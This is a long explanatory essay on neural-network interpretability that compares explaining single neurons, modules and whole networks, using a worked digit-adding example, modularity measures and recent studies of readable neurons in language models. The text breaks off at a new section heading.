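# Explaining neural networks by their modules: between single neurons and the whole network

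## Neurons, modules and whole networks as things to explain

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. People design the training process that sets these numbers but do not choose them directly. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. Interpretability is the attempt to find out, after training, what a network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers must choose how much of the network to explain at once. The smallest usual choice is a single neuron and the largest is the whole network. A module is between the two: a group of parts that might together do one job a person could name.

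### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron in this sense is a unit that computes one number, its activation. The network multiplies each number coming into the neuron by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A weight is the strength of a connection between two units. With a large positive weight, activity in one unit strongly raises the other's sum, with a negative weight it lowers it, and a weight of zero is the same as no connection. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

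Neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron takes its inputs from the layer before. Training runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. This procedure does not reward a neuron for having a meaning that people can recognise.

### The parts of a transformer

The networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This list is called the residual stream, and two kinds of components, attention heads and MLP layers, read from it and add to it. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the tokens before it and brings over a mixture of their information. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer handles each position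 separately. It expands the list into a larger set of neurons, applies the nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the size of the stream. The term "neurons" in a language model usually refers to these hidden units.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions. If h is the stream entering the layer, then

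h′ = h + Attn(h)  and  h_new = h′ + MLP(h′),

where Attn(h) is the sum of what all the layer's attention heads write. (They leave out a rescaling step.) Because every part only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original token data plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have written up to that point, so a researcher can ask what one of them contributed. A *block*, in what follows, is one attention head or one whole MLP layer.

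A network's architect chooses how to divide it into blocks, but the functions it learns in training need not follow those divisions, so a block may not be a module even if it looks like one. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers, partly because single heads, like single neurons, turn out to handle several unrelated things.

### Ablation, circuits and superposition

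The simplest way to find out what a part of a network does is to switch it off and see what fails. This is called *ablation*, though neuroscientists, who draw on evidence from injuries, speak of lesions. For example, a researcher might set a neuron's activation to zero for every input. If that is the only neuron in an image classifier that detects dogs, the classifier should get worse at recognising dogs. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and notes that the method is attractive because it tests cause and effect, while recording a neuron's activity gives only a correlation. The paper adds that the effect of disturbing a neuron can depend on which others are disturbed at the same time. A part with a working backup may therefore look useless when it is not.

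A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts, which may be whole blocks or something finer, together with the connections between them, that produces one particular behaviour. In the well-known induction circuit, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. One head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The other finds an earlier place where the current token occurred and copies what came next, so that after "Ada Lovelace" the model completes a later "Ada" with "Lovelace". In one line of work that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers define a capability by a set of test questions and accept a circuit if it recovers the full model's performance on them. Because a circuit is defined by one behaviour and a module by a job that can serve many behaviours, a circuit for adding prices and a circuit for adding dates might both run through the same adding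 module.

Single neurons are difficult to use as the basic parts of an explanation of a network because many of them stand for more than one thing. A *polysemantic neuron* responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, so any one-line description of it is likely to be wrong or incomplete.

The best-known explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Two neurons, for example, define a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles but can hold five directions if they are closer together. If usually no more than one of the five features is present at a time, later layers can tell them apart with mild interference, but each neuron now takes part in several features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 result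 by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so such neurons do not prove superposition.

### One network described three times

Suppose a small network takes an image of two handwritten digits side by side and outputs the last digit of their sum. Given a 7 and a 5, it outputs 2.

The shortest description of the network is a table with a hundred rows, each giving a pair of digits and the answer. We can use it only to predict the network's output. The table is a summary, because if each picture has 28 by 28 pixels, the network receives 1,568 numbers from the two pictures, and nobody could list every combination of them. The table is accurate only to the extent that the network recognizes the handwritten digits correctly.

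A second description has three modules. One reads the left digit, one reads the right digit, and an adder combines the two. For the example, the left reader passes on "7", the right reader passes on "5", and the adder produces 2. This description explains which steps the network takes to get its answer and which part carries out each step. It also supports predictions that the table does not. If someone ablates the left reader, the answer should stop depending on the left digit, but the right reader should still recognise fives.

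The neuron-by-neuron description explains how particular weights carry out a step. Suppose each reader has 100 hidden neurons feeding ten more, one per digit, and that the right one of the ten takes the value 1 and the others 0. The adder can then have 100 neurons of its own, one for each pair of digits. The neuron for left digit i and right digit j computes

ReLU(Lᵢ + Rⱼ − 1),

where Lᵢ and Rⱼ are the outputs of the two readers for those digits. With a 7 on the left and a 5 on the right, the neuron for (7, 5) gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Every other neuron in the adder gets zero or less, and ReLU turns that into zero. A single connection from the (7, 5) neuron to the output "2" finishes the job. The adder is easy enough to follow. The readers are another matter, since their neurons respond to strokes and gaps in the pictures. A complete account would cover 320 neurons, ten output units and 161,800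 weights, for a task that a child can do.

Many other adders are possible. One could treat each digit as an angle, with 36 degrees to the unit, like the hand of a ten-hour clock. Then 7 is 252 degrees and 5 is 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72, and 72 degrees is the digit 2. Neurons can do this with the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition by a similar strategy, based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Swapping one adder for the other changes nearly everything in the description of the adder's neurons, but leaves the table and the three-module description unchanged.

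### Structural and functional modules

Calling the digit network "three modules" combines a claim about wiring with a claim about function. The first is that the neurons of the left reader connect mostly to each other and hardly at all to those of the right reader. The second is that the left reader handles only the left digit. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, divide research on modularity in the same way. *Structural* modules are groups of neurons with dense connections inside and sparse connections between them. *Functional* modules are groups that do distinct jobs, judged by their activations and the information those contain. People often assume that the two kinds of module coincide.

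Structure is the easier of the two to measure. The usual score, Q, is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share one would expect if the same connections were placed at random. Take two equal groups with every possible connection inside each and a fraction p of the possible connections between them. The share inside is 1/(1 + p) and the expected share is one half, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

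Q is zero when everything connects to everything, and it approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the last links between the groups disappear. It doesn't have to be computed from the wiring, though. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes it twice for the same network, once from the weights between neurons and once from the correlations in their activity.

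In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested whether modular wiring leads to modular function, using a network with two densely wired groups of 100 neurons. Each group received its own handwritten digit, and the network had to name one digit or the other, depending on whether the two were both odd, both even, or mixed. One simple solution is for each group to recognise its own digit and send the other group a single bit, odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the groups and measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small readout to see which digits a group could identify, looked for the weights that mattered most for each digit, and checked whether a group's activity stayed the same when only the other group's digit changed.

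The groups did specialise, but two of the three measures showed this only once Q had passed 0.49, when fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections were in place. The measure based on weights began to rise earlier. In the later and larger study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), groups of 25 neurons again specialised only weakly at levels of Q above 0.4, which most people would call very modular. The formula for Q helps explain this. A Q of 0.4 still allows about one in nine of the possible cross-connections, or nearly 70 in each direction between groups of 25, for a message that needs only one bit. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) offers a more general account, though so far only as a proposal. In this account, what matters is whether the multi-step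 paths that signals take through the network stay within module boundaries, which a count of direct connections doesn't capture.

These are toy networks, and the authors concede that Q may not be the best measure of structure. They also noticed that one group sometimes made all the decisions while the other supplied context, which is arguably also a division of labour, though their measures did not detect it. Still, a setting that seems ideal for modules did not guarantee them, so finding clusters in a network's wiring does not show that the clusters do separate jobs.

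The inference also fails in the other direction. In the digit-adding network, someone could replace each of the twenty numbers that the readers pass to the adder with a different weighted blend of all twenty, and change the adder's incoming weights to undo the blending exactly. The output for every input would stay the same, and the information about the left digit would still be separate and usable. But that information would now lie along certain combinations of the twenty units, and each unit would carry a little information about both digits, so no sorting of the units into two groups would recover the boundary.

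### Where the idea comes from

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic argument for why complex systems have modules. It describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have a thousand parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. Simon concluded that complex systems in nature tend to consist of subsystems because systems built this way had time to evolve.

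Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its subsystems and weak, though not negligible, between them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the temperatures of the cubicles in each room have evened out, and one thermometer per room is enough to describe how temperatures across the building change from then on. Explaining a neural network by its modules relies on the assumption that something similar is true of the network. Simon's watchmaker argument does not obviously support this assumption, since training adjusts all the weights together and pausing it does not undo its progress.

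Biologists took up the idea widely. *Life's building blocks* (Huitzil and Huepe, 2024) traces it from Simon to protein domains and ecosystems. Evolution recombines protein domains into new proteins, and in ecosystems, groups of species that interact mainly with each other can keep a disturbance from spreading.

David Marr's levels of analysis are a related scheme from neuroscience. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. At the computational level, the machine performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal numerals and carry the tens. At the implementation level, it is made of gears or silicon. The three descriptions of the digit network match these levels only roughly. The table gives the function and the neurons are the implementation, but the modules belong to both the algorithmic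 and implementation levels, because they describe the steps of an algorithm and where in the network each step happens.

Around 1990, researchers were building networks with separate parts for recognising what an object is and where it is, modelled on two pathways in the brain. Between about 2018 and 2021, researchers turned to networks that nobody had designed to be modular. Watanabe and colleagues began grouping the neurons of trained networks into clusters in 2018. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) still defined modularity by connectivity alone. By 2021, Filan and colleagues were studying how well trained networks divide into clusters, and Csordás and colleagues were looking for the particular weights that each task needs.

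## What is gained and lost at each level of explanation

The three descriptions of the digit-adding network differ in length and in what they can explain. The network has only 320 neurons, so a patient person could work through all three. For a language model with a million neurons, only the input-output description is easy to produce, and it leaves the most unexplained.

### What outside testing leaves open

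A tester can describe a network's input-output behavior by giving it examples, recording its answers and looking for patterns. This takes little effort, and the same tests work on any network. But the answers don't show how the network produced them, and two networks that have given the same answers on every test so far may differ on the next input.

The two adders that could sit inside the digit network, one with a neuron for each pair of digits and one that works like a clock, give the same hundred-row table, so no test with clearly written digits would distinguish them. They can differ when a digit is ambiguous. If the right digit is a 5 and the left one is a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, the left reader might output 0.5 for each. In the first adder, the neurons for (1, 5) and (7, 5) then both compute 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, and the network gives equal scores to 6 and 2, one of which is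 right. The clock adder instead averages the hands for 1 and 7, which are at 36 and 252 degrees. The shorter arc between them passes through the top of the clock, so the average is at 324 degrees, where the 9 is. Adding 5 gives 14, so the network outputs 4, which is wrong whether the left digit is a 1 or a 7.

Rare behaviour is also hard to find from outside. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that N independent tests all miss the failure is (1 − p)^N, which is above 5 percent when p is below about 3/N. After a million tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. This holds only if the tests resemble the uses, but anyone trying to misuse the network will look for inputs that the testers didn't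 think of.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to estimate how often a model will produce rare but unacceptable behaviour without waiting to observe an example. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to the model, then use that structure to make the estimate. Winer presents this as a hope that has not yet been realised.

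Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps people test them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team is increasingly worried about losing this help as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps. If the written reasoning becomes less informative, testers will need to look inside the model more often.

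### How the work grows with the number of neurons

A neuron-by-neuron description would have predicted the clock adder's wrong answer of 4, because the description includes the arithmetic. But a full description is large, because it needs to cover how the neurons affect each other as well as give a label for each one. Labels alone don't explain a behaviour, since one neuron's effect depends on what others are doing.

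A set of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. If those neurons fall into 20 modules of 50, each module contains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, or 24,500 across all 20, and the modules themselves form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The total is then 24,690, about a twentieth of the original number.

For larger networks, one level of modules isn't enough. A million neurons have about 500 billion pairs. Dividing them into modules of 50 leaves 24.5 million pairs of neurons inside the modules, but also about 200 million pairs among the 20,000 modules themselves. Grouping the modules 50 at a time, with the same nesting as in Simon's example of the building, reduces those 200 million pairs to about 570,000. Almost all the pairs left to examine are then inside the smallest modules.

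The number of neuron pairs is a rough measure of the effort needed to explain a network. It includes many pairs that have no direct connection, and it leaves out effects that depend on three neurons together, although a thousand neurons have 166 million triples.

A more serious difficulty is the assumption behind the saving. The 190 links between modules take the place of 475,000 pairs of neurons that lie in different modules. Any two modules have 50 × 50 = 2,500 such pairs between them, and the count treats all 2,500 as a single item. If describing a link really takes d items, the total is

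24,500 + 190d.

This gives 24,690 when d = 1. When d is around 129, the links take as much work as everything inside the modules. When d = 2,500, the total is 499,500, and dividing the network into modules saves no work.

Grouping neurons into modules therefore simplifies the explanation only if each link between modules has a short description. The digit network meets this condition. A thousand weights connect the left reader to the pair-by-pair adder, but a person can describe what passes through them as "which digit is on the left". The arithmetic can't establish whether a real network is like this, because sorting any 1,000 neurons into 20 equal groups at random gives the same total of 24,690. Counting the connections between groups isn't enough either, as Béna and Goodman's experiments showed. Researchers have developed formal tests of whether a module description matches what a network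 computes, and the smaller total means very little without such a test.

### The case for modules

If the links between parts are simple, people can study each part separately. One team could work out how the left reader recognises a 7 without studying the adder, because the reader passes the adder only ten numbers. Their results would also combine with those of a team that studied only the adder. Someone who knows what each part does can predict what will happen when one fails. This is why Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, and others have looked for parts that each perform a comprehensible sub-task.

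Modules also help researchers decide which parts of a network to study. The three-module description wouldn't have predicted the wrong answer of 4 any better than the table, because "an adder combines the two digits" is true of both adders. But it would have shown where to look. Someone who wanted to know how the network combines ambiguous digits could take the readers' outputs as given and study the 3,000 weights in the pair-by-pair adder, ignoring the 158,800 in the readers. Similarly, a safety researcher who wants to know why a language model gave a deceptive answer would like to skip whatever handles French spelling. In neuroscience, knowing which brain region a skill depends on makes the next study much easier to plan, even though it doesn't explain how the skill works.

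More speculatively, developers might be able to remove an unwanted ability by switching off the module responsible for it. This would work only if the ability were confined to that module and nothing else depended on it.

Describing a network by its modules loses detail and sometimes accuracy. A researcher who labels fifty neurons "the adder" may stop examining them and miss a second function that some of them perform on unusual inputs. Such a mistake is harder to notice in a short description because it contains fewer details to check.

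### Why researchers gave up on neurons, and came back

This trade-off assumes that a neuron-level description is possible but long. For several years, many researchers doubted that it was possible, because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In an OpenAI study from the same year, only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

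Many researchers then turned to *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features are often easier to name than neurons. But the rewriting is imperfect, so studying the features means studying an approximation of the model, and nobody can interpret the error left over.

In 2026, several teams argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. If they are right, a common reason to look for larger units, that single neurons make no sense by themselves, is much weaker. Their case depends partly on how many neurons matter at once and partly on how many functions each neuron has.

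### How many neurons matter at a time

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons behind a single grammatical rule in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, the next word should be "like" and not "likes". The team estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb form. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and fixed all the others at their average activations. If m is the preference for the correct form, the *faithfulness* of the neurons they kept is

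(m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_full is the preference in the intact model and m_none is the preference when every neuron is fixed at its average. A value of 1 means that the chosen neurons do as well as the whole model. The team also ran the test in reverse, fixing only the chosen neurons, which should bring the value close to 0.

About 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better with a similar number of features. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage because researchers had measured the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Better estimates of each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap.

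Arora and colleagues took the thousand neurons with the highest scores, which allow up to half a million connections for each example, and removed the weakest connections. They had to keep roughly 100,000 connections to get above 80 percent faithfulness. So even when a short list of neurons is enough, the list of connections between them can be very long, as the number of possible pairs would suggest.

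Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used ordinary text instead of a single rule to test Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent. This is good evidence that most neurons contribute little to most predictions, but weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because the average loss over ordinary text would hardly change if a model lost a skill it seldom uses.

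It also comes from a single model. A team that posts as inneratom-ai ran the test in the other direction, on 23 open models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other families of dense models, which don't use experts, followed the same pattern less steeply:

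| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The readability of an explanation depends more on how many neurons it involves than on their share of the network. For a single token, 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. On this evidence, larger models are becoming both sparser and harder to describe neuron by neuron.

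A neuron inside an expert looks selective partly because it only receives the tokens that the router sends. In the same study, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from sorting the tokens. The team hasn't repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

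### How many jobs a neuron does

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, worked at OpenAI on some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons and helped persuade the field that neurons were messy. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread those examples. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Some of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier on which much of this research began. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another famous case, the network appeared to store a car feature by spreading it across a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata found that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and he knows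 of no other published example.

Cammarata also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but between 99 and 100 percent were in the retrained version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars of many kinds, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would predict. This is some of the best evidence in the essay because Cammarata changed the suspected cause and the problem went away, though it doesn't show that language models work the same way.

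For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many of the apparent mixtures can be explained by how they developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of triggers might think they were unrelated.

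The 90 percent figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on the weakest activation one counts and how broadly one defines a job. Different choices could make the interpretability score much higher or lower, and inneratom-ai plan a labelling study to test this.

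An Anthropic-supported project avoids some of this difficulty by looking at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" in two quite different contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is the same in both contexts.

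Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so facts were spread out, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. The 1 percent describes single occasions, so it can't be compared with Cammarata's 90 percent, which concerns a neuron's whole range of uses.

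Tigges and colleagues tested how well short descriptions predict neurons' behaviour. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the description "boats" would separate sailing stories from random text even if it missed half of what the neuron does. In a harder test, the team used the descriptions to simulate neurons token by token where they fired strongly. The simulations undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neurons. The team could also use the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

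Most neurons in the study had either a single function or one that far outweighed the others, and most of their influence came from their strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are still polysemantic. Their results support a more modest but better tested claim than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect neurons to be fairly clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that overlapping features everywhere in a model would produce too much interference. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, so any overlap is more likely to occur there.

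### Doubts about what readable neurons explain

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. His first criticism predates the measurements in papers by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap, but the second still applies, because knowing what a neuron detects doesn't explain how thousands of them produce an answer.

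According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the leading models work inside, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be right, because someone could label all thousand neurons in the earlier count and still have 499,500 pairs to explain. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw no large change in the prospects for interpretability, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports his complaint that it stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata accepts that the result is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

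Another objection is about the text researchers use to test their explanations. People want to look inside models largely because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should therefore be shown to work on unfamiliar text, and should tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. testingthewaters suggests testing on gibberish, patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, the rare "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, the documents that developers use to shape a model's character, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

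A neuron description based only on the texts that make the neuron fire may fail on new inputs, just as an input-output table for the whole network may. Goodfire's researchers partly avoid this problem by also tracing which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later ones use its output. That gives them a reason to expect the description to hold on new inputs, though it doesn't replace a test on the kinds of text in the list.

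There is some evidence that readable neurons have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. For tasks like these, a few well-chosen neurons may be enough, and it may be unnecessary to divide the whole network into modules first.

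### Whether readable neurons still need modules

AI agents can already write descriptions of neurons in bulk, and Cammarata wants them to run experiments at the same scale. An agent doesn't need a short explanation in the way a person does, so it could search an enormous catalogue of neurons and pick out the ones that matter for a question. Even if an agent could work without modules, someone has to check its answer. If an accurate answer involves thousands of neurons, the agent will have to group them before a person can follow it.

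Arora and colleagues ran into this problem with far fewer neurons. They asked a Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and automatic tracing found 257 neurons that contributed to the answer, Austin. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, four for the ideas "capital", "state", "Dallas" and "Texas" and two for the outputs "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state, as one would expect if those neurons represent Texas. This scaling changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

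A reader learns from this experiment that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, which is a statement about groups of neurons. Arora and colleagues conclude that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for principled ways of clustering them. Such clusters would be something like modules, even though this work is some of the strongest evidence for studying neurons.

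But the six groups are not yet modules. The researchers chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand and found the groups with a single question, whereas a module should do the same job in many behaviours. There is a little evidence of this for one neuron, labelled "say a capital". For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing the strength of this neuron alone was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state's name.

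Readable neurons would make modules easier to find and to check. A researcher could group neurons by what they do as well as by how they are wired, and compare a group's proposed job with the jobs of its members. If someone labels a group of fifty neurons "addition" and ten of them respond to French spelling, the label is probably wrong or incomplete. Such mistakes are much harder to see when the neurons are unreadable.

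A group of neurons on the same subject may still have complicated relations with the rest of the network. The neurons Shone and Dunlap relate to a single fact could cluster neatly by meaning and still have no simple boundary. How much modules reduce the pair count depends on the links between them, which in a transformer run through the residual stream. If Linsefors is right that overlapping features are mostly found there, the insides of modules could be easier to read than the connections between them. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers is more encouraging, but they looked at individual neurons, and a link from a module of 50 would carry the combined output of all 50.

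## Conditions for an accurate and useful module explanation

Dividing a network into modules shortens an explanation only if each link between modules has a short description. Even then, the explanation can be wrong about what a module does or leave out other neurons that affect the answer. Researchers need to check separately whether the link descriptions are short, whether the explanation is accurate, and whether it is complete.

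### Few variables across the boundary

In Simon's example of a building divided into rooms and cubicles, each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short period. Over a long period, the rooms affect each other, but only through an aggregate such as a room's average temperature.

A researcher can ignore most of a weak interaction between modules, and can briefly describe even a very strong one if it passes through only a few variables. The interactions in Simon's building are both weak and limited to a few variables. In the digit network, the left reader has to affect the adder strongly because it has no other route to the output, and changing the digit it passes on always changes the answer. The link is still easy to explain because the ten numbers that cross it stand for one digit.

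Many weak connections can be hard to describe. Two modules of 50 neurons have 2,500 possible connections between them. If each one changes the receiving module's total input by 0.01, together they change it by 25 when all the changes have the same sign, but typically by only about 0.5 when the signs are random. The total depends on which neurons are active, so a researcher can't dismiss the connections just because each is small.

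A description with few variables fails if it leaves out something that the receiving module uses. The description "which digit is on the left" has ten possible values, and none of them fits a scrawl for which the left reader outputs 0.5 for both 1 and 7. Giving a score for every digit fixes this, but the description then has ten variables instead of one.

### One job, needed for some tasks and not others

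A person should be able to state a module's job in a phrase, and the module should do that job on every input that requires it. Suppose a group of neurons adds two digits when their sum is below ten, and other neurons handle the rest. Calling the group "the adder" is correct for only 55 of the 100 possible pairs, and someone who tested it only with small digits would miss the error.

A module also shouldn't be equally necessary for everything the network does. Cutting the power to a computer stops every program, but doesn't show what any of them does. Jonas and Kording (2017) ran into this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, when they applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip used in the Atari game console. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors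 had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games.

Removing any one of the remaining 385 transistors stopped some games but not others. Some were necessary only for *Donkey Kong*, so a researcher might call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording describe this conclusion as "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game. They think the experiment would have been more informative if the chip could have repeated a single operation. Similarly, someone who tests a language model on prices but never on dates may mistake a general adding module for a price module.

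Neuroscientists often use a stricter test called *double dissociation*. Damage to one part must impair function A but not function B, and damage to another part must do the reverse. In the digit network, ablating the left reader should leave the network able to use the right digit, and vice versa. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) calls this test the gold standard for establishing modularity and applies it to directions that run across many neurons.

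Half of this pattern would be much weaker evidence, because if both functions depend on one shared resource, damage may impair the harder function and spare the easier one. But a single resource can't produce a double dissociation, provided that having more of it never makes either function worse. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. Suppose function A works worse after lesion 1 than after lesion 2, while function B works better. Then the resource must be lower after lesion 1 to explain A but higher to explain B, which is a contradiction.

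The proof rules out a single shared resource, but it doesn't show that the two functions have separate parts. Suppose two parts, x and y, each have the value 1 when intact and 0 when removed. Function A has strength (2x + y)/3, function B has strength (x + 2y)/3, and each fails if its strength drops below one half. Removing x reduces A to 1/3 and B to 2/3, so only A fails. Removing y makes only B fail. This is a perfect double dissociation, although both parts contribute to both functions.

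*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) also examined a double dissociation, in a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separable components. Damage could selectively impair the network's reading of either concrete or abstract words. Plaut compared many lesions of equal size, and their effects varied enough to cast doubt on conclusions from a single case. People who study artificial networks can avoid relying on a single case more easily than neurologists can, because they can restore a network and damage it again repeatedly.

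### Swapping values between runs

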